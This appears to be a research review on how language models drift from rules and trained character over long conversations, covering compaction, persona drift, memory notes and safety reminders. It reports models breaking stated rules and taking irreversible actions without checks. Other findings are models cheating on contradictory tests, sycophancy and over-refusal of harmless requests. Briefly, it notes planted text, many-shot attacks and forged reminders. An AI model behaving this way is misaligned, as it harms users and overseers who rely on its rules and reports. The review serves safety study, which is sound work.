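Compaction can remove a rule from the context, whereas distance and competing text leave it there. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested the effect of compaction on seven models. Each session stated a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, continued with routine work, and ended with a request to do what the rule forbade. With the full history in context, no model broke the rule. After one round of compaction, they broke it in 30% of sessions. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1.

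A separate model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. Where the rule had survived, there were no violations in 90 sessions. Where the summary had dropped it, the violation rate was 38%. (Some of these sessions included text planted to push the rule out of the summary.)

Chen then separated the effect of deleting the rule from the effect of context length in GLM-5.1. The model never broke the rule in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. When given a summary that omitted the rule, the model broke it 60% of the time, and restoring the rule to the same summary brought violations back to zero. This is much clearer causal evidence than the attention studies offer, although 5,900 tokens is too short to rule out drift in a very long session.

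GLM-5.1 had looked safe because it wrote good summaries. Its violation rate was 7% when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. A test that reports one score per agent would lead readers to blame or credit the wrong component.

Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so the headline figure is probably too high for developers who allow longer ones. The violation rate was 7% with a 300-word limit and 28% with a 15-word limit. Compaction did not raise violations when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved, but it raised them by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user. Copying the rule back word for word after each compaction, which added about 47 tokens, brought violations back to zero in all seven models.

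Software that selects old messages by topic can lose a rule in a similar way. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) describes a system that stores standing instructions separately from the rest of the conversation. Without that store, its score for following instructions fell from 8.18 to 1.95.

Deleting a rule does much less harm when the model would have behaved well without it. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations of arbitrary company rules by 50 points, but raised violations of common safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, by only 6. Models often refuse requests that violate these norms even with no rule in the context, as they should if they have internalised the norms.

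### Drift and training data

The newest models in these studies were available by June 2026, so the rates may not hold for models released since. More fundamentally, none of the studies varies whether the training data contained reminders. Each experiment therefore fills in cells of the two-by-two test for only one kind of model, and outsiders mostly don't know whether that kind was trained with reminders. Gemma 4 may resist drift better than Mistral Large 3 because of something in its training, but the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to reminders.

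Li and colleagues propose that a model might drift from a rule given early in a conversation because it had little practice at following such rules. Developers trained chatbots to continue text or answer single messages, but users then held long conversations with them. This explanation doesn't depend on reminders in the training data.

*DIAL* (October 2026) describes a model fine-tuned to bring a concept into its replies when a line of text specifies it. When the line appeared only in the first turn, the model stopped bringing in the concept from the second turn onwards, even after training in which half the requests came with earlier conversation turns. A learned need for a nearby cue could explain this, but so could ordinary drift. Telling them apart would require a second model trained on the same replies, with the line placed many turns earlier.

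## Does character learned in training also drift in long conversations?

A rule in a system prompt can lose its influence because later text pushes it further back or a summary drops it. Neither can happen to a habit trained into the weights, because the weights are the same at turn 50 as at turn 1. But a model's behaviour also depends on its context, which keeps changing. In some conversations, models stop behaving like the assistant their developers trained, even though the trained behaviour didn't come from anything in the context.

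### Finding the trained character inside a model

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for this character in the internal activity of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable traits. The researchers found a direction for the default assistant in four steps.

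1. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester or ghost, and had the model answer 240 questions under each prompt.
2. A second model judged whether each answer really played the role, and the researchers dropped roles with too few convincing answers.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role. They did the same for the model answering as itself.
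4. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the vector for the model answering as itself. The result is the Assistant Axis.

A reply's position on the axis is the projection of its activations onto this direction. Roles such as consultant and reviewer are near the assistant end, while roles such as ghost and bard are near the other. The researchers also ran a standard statistical analysis of how the roles differ, without singling out the assistant, and the main direction it found was similar to the axis.

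Pushing the activations along the axis changed what the models wrote. Qwen normally gave its own name when prompted to act as a debugger. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested model had no system prompt, so any character it started with came from training. It stayed close to its usual position when helping with code or writing, but moved far towards the other end in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about whether AI is conscious. All three tested models showed this pattern, whichever model played the user.

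This apparent drift may have little to do with the number of turns. The content of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model may be far from its default at turn 15 because the user's messages have become more emotional, and it might have gone just as far if the user had started that way. As the researchers acknowledge, the effects of message content and conversation length are hard to separate, because a user's fifteenth message depends on the previous fourteen.

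The drift is also reversible. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice. The user then asked for several ordinary explanations, and the model's position returned to the normal range. Qwen refused the next harmful request in about half of the repeated runs, without anyone reminding it of a rule.

Position on the axis is related to harmful behaviour, but not very closely. In another test, the first turn gave the model a role and an unrelated question, and the second turn made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Replies near the assistant end were rarely followed by harmful ones. The other end includes both good and bad characters. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, but the model complied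 more often when playing the demon.

### Limiting the movement

The researchers tried to keep models near their default with activation capping, which changes the activations $h$ at a layer to

$$h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0),$$

where $v$ is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\tau$ is 10 and a token's position is 6, the formula moves it up by 4. If its position is already 12, nothing changes. The best settings applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

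On prompts that assigned the model a harmful role, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The evidence that capping prevents drift is weaker because it comes from a few conversations that the researchers replayed with the same user messages. In one, the user was developing a theory about AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, it was more careful and encouraged healthier behaviour. Capping also improved similar conversations with emotionally vulnerable users. But a real user would have reacted to the better replies, so a replay can't show how the whole conversation would have gone.

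Lu and colleagues conclude that training moves a model towards the assistant character but "only loosely tethers" it there. They didn't test frontier or reasoning models, so current products may stay in character more reliably.

### Very long coding sessions

Fifteen turns of coding barely changed those three models, but *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu et al., 2026) studied a much longer session, a real one with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. The researchers copied the context at 12 points and asked 23 models unrelated questions, such as which programming language they like best. A model might say it has no preferences in a fresh chat but choose Python after the coding session. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like), and the researchers compared these scores with scores after meaningless filler of the same length.

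The real session lowered the score by at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell by 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1's hardly changed. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5's score fell by 1.20 and GPT-6's barely changed, so newer models don't consistently drift less.

In an extension of the study to 57 sessions, the change was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and shrank slightly afterwards. Compaction made no consistent difference across 169 occasions. Shuffled text from the same session, or text from an unrelated one, had about the same effect as the original text. The models seem to have reacted to the kind of text in their context rather than to its gradual accumulation.

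It is also unclear how much this matters for alignment. A model that names a favourite language hasn't broken a safety rule, and the models still correctly identified themselves as AI. The result also depends on the judge. Across the 57 sessions, the main judge found an average fall of 0.165 points, but five judges disagreed about whether scores fell or rose on average. They did agree on which models drifted more.

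### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

The effects of safety training, like style, can weaken in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI gave no figure for how often this happened.

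Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to cause failures. As conversations grew longer, the October version of GPT-5 also held up better than an earlier one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then reported that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Without the starting rates, it's hard to know how many failures remained. The 2026 tests also differ slightly from the 2025 ones because they measure whether a model uses earlier signs of danger to interpret a later request, which a longer conversation can make easier.

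Anthropic ran its suicide and self-harm tests without a system prompt, so they come closer to measuring what training alone achieved. The table shows how often three models responded appropriately when given a single message with clear risk, when tested in a multi-turn conversation, and when continuing a real conversation that an older Claude model had begun.

| Model | Single message | Multi-turn conversation | Older model's conversation |
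|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The three tests use different conversations and standards, so the fall from left to right isn't due only to length. Opus 4.5 even did better in the last column than in the one before it. Comparing the models is more useful. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 are 1.4 points apart on single messages but 55 points apart when they continue an older model's conversation, so a single-message test would have missed most of the difference.

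Anthropic ran a similar test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of the older conversations, compared with 37% for Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to push back more. Anthropic hadn't selected conversations in which the older model had clearly gone wrong, so some may not have needed correction. Still, how well the same model recovers can depend on what went wrong earlier in the conversation.

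### Earlier text as evidence

In-context learning is one explanation for why earlier replies might change a trained character. The model picks up a pattern from examples in its context without any change to its weights. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues, among others, studied the many-shot version, in which performance keeps improving over dozens or hundreds of examples.

Models can also learn patterns that nobody meant to teach. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) describes classification tasks in which the examples of one category were long and those of the other were short. The models generally began using length to predict the category after about eight examples.

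On the Bayesian account, training gives a model prior odds on which character it should be playing, and each example in the context multiplies those odds. For a trained persona $T$, another persona $O$ and examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$\frac{P(T \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(O \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(O)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid T)}{P(x_i \mid O)}.$$

Suppose the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of the trained persona, and each example favours the other persona by 1.5 to 1. After $n$ examples, the odds are $1000/1.5^n$ to 1.

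| Examples | Odds, trained persona to other | Probability of other persona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 132 to 1 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 17 to 1 | 5% |
| 17 | about 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 24 | 1 to 17 | 94% |

The character seems to change very little over the first ten examples, and then it changes quickly. If stronger training raises the prior odds from a thousand to a million, the number of examples needed to change the character only doubles, from 17 to 34.

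Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fitted a formula of this kind to models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction training lowered the prior probability of unwanted behaviour, but enough examples in the prompt still brought the behaviour back. Attackers exploit this effect to get harmful answers from models with safety training. The researchers don't claim to prove that models are Bayesian, because several other formulas fit about equally well.

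Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the account on personas. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 yes-or-no answers that fitted a persona its training had suppressed, such as a narcissist, and measured how often its next answer fitted too. As they added more answers, the probability of a fitting reply rose slowly at first and then suddenly, as the account predicted.

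They found that each extra example adds less evidence than the one before, so the total grows as $n^{1-\alpha}$ instead of $n$. The 17 examples calculated above are therefore a lower bound. If the first example still favours the other persona by 1.5 to 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5 (an invented value), it takes about 290 examples to reach even odds.

Bigelow and colleagues also pushed the model's activations towards or away from the persona, much as Lu and colleagues did with the Assistant Axis. The push acted like a change in the prior odds. Their formula predicted how many examples it would take to switch the model to the persona at each strength of push, and the predictions correlated at 0.97 with the actual numbers. But the models were small, and the examples were yes-or-no answers, which are much more uniform than a real conversation.

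Attention decay predicts that a prompt loses influence as the text gets longer, whatever the text contains. On the Bayesian account, length alone has no effect, and fifty replies in the trained character should make the fifty-first more likely to stay in character. This fits the stability Lu and colleagues saw in coding conversations.

The simple version can't be the whole explanation. It gives a message from turn 2 the same weight as one from turn 15, whereas the Assistant Axis results suggest that the latest message counts for a lot. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) also reports drift in the opposite direction. Over 100 turns, models prompted to be sarcastic became less hostile, and models prompted to be cold became warmer. Under the simple version, the growing record of sarcastic replies should have reinforced the sarcasm, but the models moved back towards their usual style,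 so the effect of their character training lasted longer than the effect of the prompt.

### Notes from earlier sessions

Trained habits can also fail at the start of a new conversation if the model carries over information from an earlier one. Many agents now keep a memory, a file of notes that they write in one session and read in the next. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested how harmless notes affect later behaviour.

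In one experiment, an agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The agent finished the job and wrote a note. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with much higher stakes, such as a large payment, and counted how often the agent took an irreversible action without asking the user or running an available safety check.

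Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed to check less than 1% of the time. With a note of a sentence or two about an unrelated chore, Sonnet 4.6 failed to check 66% to 81% of the time and Opus 4.7 failed 35% to 58% of the time, depending on the type of task. So both models had a reliable habit of checking, but a short, unrelated note often overrode it.

The problem arose partly because the agents overgeneralised when writing notes. A judge model rated 93% of the notes as broader than the user's instruction. For example, "no need to ask" about one file became a general rule. The agents also overgeneralised when reading, since raw transcripts, which preserved the original situation, still raised the rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60%. Notes usually did more harm than transcripts, perhaps because a note states a rule outright, while a transcript is only one example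 of someone following it.

Other habits changed in the same way. After users had asked for kindness following a painful event, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. After users had complained about feedback that was too gentle, Opus 4.7 found flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

In a third experiment, agents spent ten sessions correctly updating out-of-date software tests. They then took a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, so passing them requires cheating. The notes raised cheating from 29% to 74% in Claude Opus 4.8, but only from 18% to 19% in Claude Fable 5. Greater ability doesn't explain the difference between the two models, because among the Sonnet and Opus models, the stronger ones were affected more. Most of the models Liang and colleagues tested were Claude models, so other developers' models may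 respond differently.

### Comparing drift in two models

A model can therefore have internalised a behaviour and still lose it when the context strongly favours a different one, so drift in a single model isn't evidence that the model depends on reminders.

A difference in drift between two otherwise identical models would be more informative. Suppose a model trained without reminders starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 on good behaviour when nobody reminds it, and a model trained with reminders starts with odds of 100 to 1. In a fresh conversation, they behave well 99.9% and 99.0% of the time. In 200 test conversations each, the model trained with reminders would fail about twice and the other probably not at all, a difference that could easily be chance.

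If both models then see 14 examples of bad behaviour, each multiplying the odds of bad behaviour by 1.5, the first model still behaves well 77% of the time and the second only 26%. Training-induced dependence grows from 0.9 percentage points to about 52, although the reminders in training had the same effect on the prior odds in both tests. If the reminders had changed neither those odds nor how the model responds to examples, the two models would drift at the same rate.

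## How much do reminders help, and what do they cost?

Reminders usually make a model follow a rule more often in its next few replies. They rarely restore the behaviour completely, and some make models refuse harmless requests. None of the experiments below varied whether the model had seen reminders in training, so they can't show whether that training makes a model depend on reminders.

### Five ways to correct a drifting persona

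*Prompting Against Persona Drift*, the most thorough comparison, gave four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B) the persona of a student with frequent or occasional ADHD symptoms. Each model told a friend, played by DeepSeek, about its school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 from each speaker. After every four turns, the same four models rated the student's recent behaviour on 18 items from a clinical questionnaire. Total scores could range from 0 to 54, with higher scores indicating stronger symptoms.

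The experiment had 1,200 conversations, 200 in each of six conditions. One condition had no intervention. Four others each inserted one of two texts, either the full persona again or a two-sentence reminder to reflect the persona in the system prompt, on one of two schedules. The fixed schedule inserted the text after turns 8, 16 and 24. The adaptive schedule checked the score every four turns from turn 8 to turn 24, and inserted the text if the score had moved by about 4.3 points since turn 4.

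The last condition was also adaptive. A separate monitor model compared the latest ratings with those from turn 4, then wrote the student two to four sentences on which behaviours to show more or less of. In every condition, the inserted text disappeared after one reply.

| Intervention | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Reduction in rate of decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
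| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, adaptive | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, adaptive | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about the drifted behaviour, adaptive | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

All five interventions slowed the decline, but none stopped it. The percentages come from a statistical model and cover only the period after turn 8, when the interventions could start to work. Without any intervention, the score fell by about 20 points, roughly 8 of them by turn 8.

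Adaptive timing had no clear advantage. One likely reason is that it adds a reminder only after the model has drifted. It also added more text, with a median of five short reminders or four re-injections of the full persona per conversation, compared with three on the fixed schedule. Re-injection worked somewhat better than the short reminder overall, but the difference wasn't statistically significant for either level of symptoms alone.

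The 87% figure is impressive but hard to interpret. The monitor worked from the same 18 ratings that the researchers used to measure success, so it may have steered the model toward scoring well on those ratings. It also saw the recent conversation and wrote a new reminder each time, and the experiment doesn't show how much each of these advantages contributed. The target was the model's own behaviour at turn 4, so the monitor would have preserved a poor portrayal as readily as a good one.

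A persona is also a poor stand-in for a safety rule. A model playing a restless, careless student has to act against its usual style, so its training probably works against the reminder. Training should support a reminder to be honest. The percentages are therefore not estimates of how much reminders would improve safety.

### How quickly the effect fades

On the fixed schedule, the student's average score rose by 0.8 points over the four-turn intervals with a re-injection and fell by 5.2 points over those without one. With the short reminder, it fell by 0.6 and 4.8 points respectively. Part of the difference comes from the steep early decline before any intervention. In separate runs, using five interventions instead of three reduced the total fall from about 16 points to 14 for the short reminder and barely changed it for re-injection.

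Each text disappeared after one reply, so the experiment can't show whether the model needed the text to be recent or only present. A reminder that stayed in the context might have worked for longer.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, offer a simple mathematical account of drift and reminders. They had three open models play customers with a goal, such as changing a flight, and restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. They measured drift as the divergence $D_t$ between the model's distribution over next tokens and that of GPT-4.1, given the same goal and conversation. Leaving out random noise, and using the straight line they fitted to the changes, their model is

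$$D_{t+1} = D_t + a + bD_t - \delta_t,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder and is zero at turns without one. If $b$ is between −1 and 0, the divergence moves towards a resting level of $-a/b$ and stays near it.

In this model, a single reminder can't permanently lower the divergence. If it lowers the divergence by $\delta$ at one turn, the reduction remaining $k$ turns later is $\delta(1+b)^k$. With $b = -0.5$, half of the reduction remains after one turn and an eighth after three. A lasting improvement requires a new reminder every few turns, or a change in the model that alters $a$ or $b$.

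With reminders, the estimated resting level for LLaMA 3.1 8B fell from 20.4 to 17.6. A judge model scored how well the customers kept to their goals and profiles on a five-point scale, and these scores rose by 0.2 to 0.6 points across the models. But two reminders in a short conversation can't show that the resting level would stay lower, and Dongre and colleagues saw drift resume in some cases. The evidence that there is a resting level isn't strong. Random noise makes an unusually high reading likely to be followed by a lower one, which can produce a negative $b$ even if the model has no tendency to return to a resting level.

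The student personas showed no sign of settling by turn 28. The persona researchers suggest a possible explanation but didn't test it. A customer-service agent keeps asking about the customer's goal, and those questions may act as accidental reminders, while the student's friend never mentioned the persona.

### When there are several rules to remember

A model can also neglect a rule within a single reply. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, compares this to failures of prospective memory, the human ability to remember to do something later. Mittal gave three models a formatting rule along with other work, such as maths problems. With no added work, o4-mini followed the rule 86% of the time. This fell to 67% when it also had to solve five maths problems, but rose to 93% with a version of the prompt that had a reminder at the end. With this version, all three models followed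 the rule at least 90% of the time for every type of added work.

Much of that recovery may have other causes. The version with a reminder also put the rule under a heading in capital letters and left out another writing task, so the replies were much shorter. A second, better-controlled experiment combined one to five rules with up to three maths problems and compared results with and without a closing reminder, changing nothing else. A reply counted as a success if it followed every rule.

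In that experiment, the reminder added an average of 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.7 for DeepSeek-V3.1. The effect in individual combinations ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20. With ten prompts per combination, 20 points is two replies, so much of that range could be noise. The averages also include easy cases in which the models followed the rules almost every time and had little room to improve. Still, a general reminder to follow all the instructions didn't reliably help when there were several. Mittal suggests a separate reminder for each rule, which would take up more of the context.

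Models needed more help with some rules than others. Adding a maths problem lowered DeepSeek's compliance with a required closing phrase by 50 points, while all three models kept avoiding forbidden words. A ban applies to every word the model writes, but a closing phrase has to wait until everything else is finished. However, each kind of rule had only six prompts, and some bans failed badly in the long debugging sessions described earlier.

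### What recovery shows

If a short reminder brings a behaviour back, the model could still follow the rule but wasn't applying it. The two-sentence reminder in the persona experiment didn't describe ADHD. To act on it, a model had to use the description in the system prompt, which must therefore still have been available to it. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that models in such conversations could keep describing their persona consistently when asked, even as their behaviour drifted from it.

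Re-injection supplies the rule again, so it is a weaker test of whether the original rule was still available than a reminder that only refers back to it. Comparing the two can help a developer find the cause of a failure. If compaction has deleted the rule, the second kind of reminder has nothing to refer to, but re-injection should work. If both work, the rule was probably still available.

Neither test can show why the model had stopped applying the rule. Mittal suggests that a demanding task crowds out the rule inside the model, but didn't examine the models' internal activity.

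### Reminders to behave safely

A reminder can't bring out a behaviour the model never learned. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, asked 72 models to control a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. They then took the 17 models that had violated medical ethics more than 80% of the time and tried self-reminder, a method that adds text before and after the request asking the model to be responsible and avoid harmful content.

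With the reminder, the average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. It fell in 15 of the 17 models, but even the best of these had a rate of 71.9%. These were the least safe models in the study, so a model with better safety training might respond more strongly to a reminder. The reminder was also very general and didn't mention patients, medicines or alarms, and many of the harmful instructions sounded like ordinary robot commands.

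Self-reminder had no consistent effect on how often models refused harmless instructions. By far the largest change was in MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, which went from refusing 7.0% of them to refusing 96.3%. Even with the reminder, it still violated medical ethics in response to at least 71.9% of the harmful instructions.

In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents in 1,072 simulated work tasks, each with two versions of the instructions. The Trust version said the agent was trusted to work independently within normal limits. The Warning version prohibited actions outside normal operations and added, "You must pay attention to the safety risks of your own actions." Another model played a user who pressed the agent to do something unsafe.

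Most agents behaved more safely with the Warning version. It helped least with robustness failures, in which an agent relies on misleading information or loses track of its task over many steps. In one task, an agent approved a building permit because a summary listed every inspection as passed, although the records it had just checked showed that a fire inspection was still pending. A general warning about risk may not help an agent that doesn't recognise it is taking a risk.

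The experiment had no neutral version, so part of the difference may come from the Trust version making agents less careful. The warning was also in the agent's standing instructions, so the experiment tested what those instructions say and doesn't show whether repeating them helps.

### The cost in refusals and ability

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, which gives developers another place to put a reminder. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, built a method called SafeRemind that inserts a question such as whether the request violates safety policies. At the end of each line of reasoning, it measures the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token,

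$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

which is low when the model is nearly certain what to write next. If $H$ is below 0.5, the software inserts the question, at most once per answer. The idea is to make the model reconsider just as it is committing to a course of action.

The table compares this with reminders at fixed positions, for a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 billion parameters.

| Position of the reminder | Safe answers to harmful requests | Harmless questions refused | Maths problems solved |
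|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| Always in the prompt | 86.0% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
| Always in the reasoning | 100.0% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| Always in the answer | 99.0% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
| In the reasoning when entropy is low | 90.0% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

The reminder in the reasoning step made every answer in the safety test safe, but the model also refused almost a third of the harmless questions. SafeRemind was somewhat less safe but avoided most of the loss in maths performance. Timing therefore mattered here, unlike in the persona experiment, mainly because it reduced the side effects. SafeRemind also acts before the model gives its answer, while the adaptive schedule for personas acted only after the judges had detected several drifted replies.

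Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how many requests are harmful. On one benchmark, SafeRemind raised the share of safe answers to harmful questions from 75.0% to 96.5%, and refusals of harmless ones from 4.4% to 19.2%. If 100 out of 1,000 such questions were harmful, the model would answer about 22 more harmful questions safely and refuse about 133 more harmless ones. The harmless questions were chosen to sound suspicious ("What kind of drug is crack?"), so refusals should increase less in ordinary conversations.

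Tailored reminders were less effective than fixed phrases in this case: 68% of the model's answers were safe when it wrote its own reminder for each harmful request, compared with 90% with fixed phrases. Kim and colleagues found that the tailored reminders were often vague, apparently because the harmful request had influenced them. The persona experiment avoided this problem by having a separate model write the instruction.

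### Anthropic's long conversation reminder

A public dispute in 2025 over a reminder in Anthropic's Claude apps shows another drawback. Anthropic's *System Prompts*, a page of instructions used in those apps, includes an April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 that describes the long conversation reminder. Anthropic adds this reminder to the end of the user's message to help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations. The prompt gives no minimum length for a long conversation.

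The fullest account of the complaints is an opinion piece by a user, Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, which quotes parts of the reminder. According to these quotations, Claude should:

- never begin a reply by praising the user's question or idea;
- evaluate theories critically and point out their flaws;
- give honest feedback even if the user won't like it;
- look for signs of mania, psychosis or loss of contact with reality, and avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved.

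These are reasonable aims for a chatbot that might otherwise flatter its users or encourage delusions. Fitzgerald objected mainly to how the reminder worked. Users could read it in Claude's visible reasoning, so they learned that Claude had been told to watch them for symptoms of mental illness. The reminder appeared regardless of the topic, and Claude could turn from a friendly collaborator into a critic partway through a project. One user complained that every long conversation had turned into a discussion of the reminders.

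The article relies on personal experience and reports from other users, so it doesn't show how common these problems were. Its claims of serious psychological harm go well beyond that evidence. But the complaint about a sudden change in tone is plausible. Repeating Claude's instructions should have made little difference if it had kept to them all along. If it had gradually become more flattering, users might have got used to that, and a successful correction would have felt like a change of personality.

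The April 2026 prompt still lists the long conversation reminder, along with five others, including ones about cybersecurity and ethics. Claude's instructions are to follow a reminder if it is relevant and otherwise carry on as normal. The prompt also includes the mental health rule from the start of the conversation, so Claude no longer needs a reminder to introduce it. Under the prompt, reasonable disagreements with Claude don't count as detachment from reality, which addresses one of the users' worries.

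It isn't clear that Anthropic made any of these choices because of the complaints. *Evolution of Claude system prompts*, a developer's comparison of the published versions, found that the section on reminders hadn't changed since Anthropic introduced it. But Anthropic could have rewritten the reminder itself without changing that section.

### The case for and against relying on reminders

A developer could accept that a model needs reminders and keep supplying them, since changing a reminder takes minutes and doesn't require retraining. If a reminder has side effects, the developer can reword it, limit it to certain conversations or remove it. For example, Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* explains that its coding product used to tell Claude to write no comments in code by default. That instruction was wrong for some requests, and Anthropic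 now recommends relying more on the model's judgement.

Text in the context is also easier to inspect than a change to the weights. Fitzgerald argues that safety measures should be built into training or work invisibly, but he could identify the cause of the behaviour he disliked only because the reminder was visible. Other behaviour is harder to trace. Fortune's *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (2026) reported that nobody, including Anthropic, seemed to fully understand why.

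But outsiders can see only some of the text that companies put into conversations. For current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* contains one version of the main prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions for other chats.

The main argument against relying on reminders is that they can be missing. Anthropic's updates to the prompts for its apps don't apply when other companies use the same models through its API, so those companies have to supply any instructions they want. Software can also fail to insert a reminder, and anyone running an open-weight model can leave it out.

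Missing reminders matter more when someone removes them deliberately than when they go missing by chance. Model A, the invented model, follows a rule 95% of the time with a reminder and 70% without one. If the reminder is missing from a random 2% of conversations, the overall rate falls only to 94.5%. But someone who wants the model to break the rule can remove the reminder every time, which lowers the rate to 70% in their conversations.

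Users can also forge reminders. The Opus 4.7 prompt warns Claude that users can add text to their own messages and pretend it came from Anthropic. It also says Anthropic will never send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions, so Claude has reason to distrust one that does. That rule doesn't help Claude recognise a fake reminder that makes it needlessly strict. Putting genuine reminders in mid-conversation system messages, which ordinary users can't write, gives better protection. Even then, a model trained to be suspicious of inserted instructions may ignore a genuine reminder.

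These risks are often acceptable for a product-specific rule, which the developer may want to change soon. For a rule against helping someone build a weapon, a reminder can be a useful extra safeguard, as long as the model also follows the rule reliably without one.

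## Does a reminder that is always present in training become a condition for good behaviour?

A reminder that is always present in training can become a condition for good behaviour, because the model could learn to follow the rule only when reminded instead of in general. Ordinary training probably teaches some of both, and the balance between them determines how well the model behaves once the reminders stop. There are no direct measurements of this effect for repeated reminders, so most of the evidence comes from other cues that were present throughout training and absent afterwards.

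### A model with two weights

A model with only two weights is enough to show the effect. It works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a reply follows the rule. Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50%, 2 to 88% and 4 to 98%. The model's log-odds are $b$ without a reminder and $b + r$ with one, so

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + rc)}},$$

where $P$ is the probability of following the rule and $c$ is 1 if there is a reminder and 0 if not. The weight $b$ is the general tendency to follow the rule, and $r$ is what the reminder adds.

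Every training reply follows the rule, so training minimises $-\log P$. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta b = \eta\,(1 - P), \qquad \Delta r = \eta\,c\,(1 - P).$$

If the reminder is in every example, $c$ is always 1 and the two weights rise by the same amount.

Suppose training stops when the model's log-odds with a reminder, $b + r$, reach 4. If both weights start at 0, each ends at 2, and the model follows the rule 88% of the time without a reminder. But most chat models already respond to reminders. If $r$ starts at 3 and $b$ at 0, the log-odds only have to rise by 1, split equally between the two weights. $b$ then ends at 0.5, and the model follows the rule 62% of the time without a reminder. If the developer had removed the reminders from the examples, $b$ would have had to reach 4 before training stopped.

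| Reminders in training | Initial effect of reminder | Final $b$ | Final $r$ | Follows rule when reminded | Follows rule when not reminded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | $r = 0$ | 2 | 2 | 98% | 88% |
| Always | $r = 3$ | 0.5 | 3.5 | 98% | 62% |
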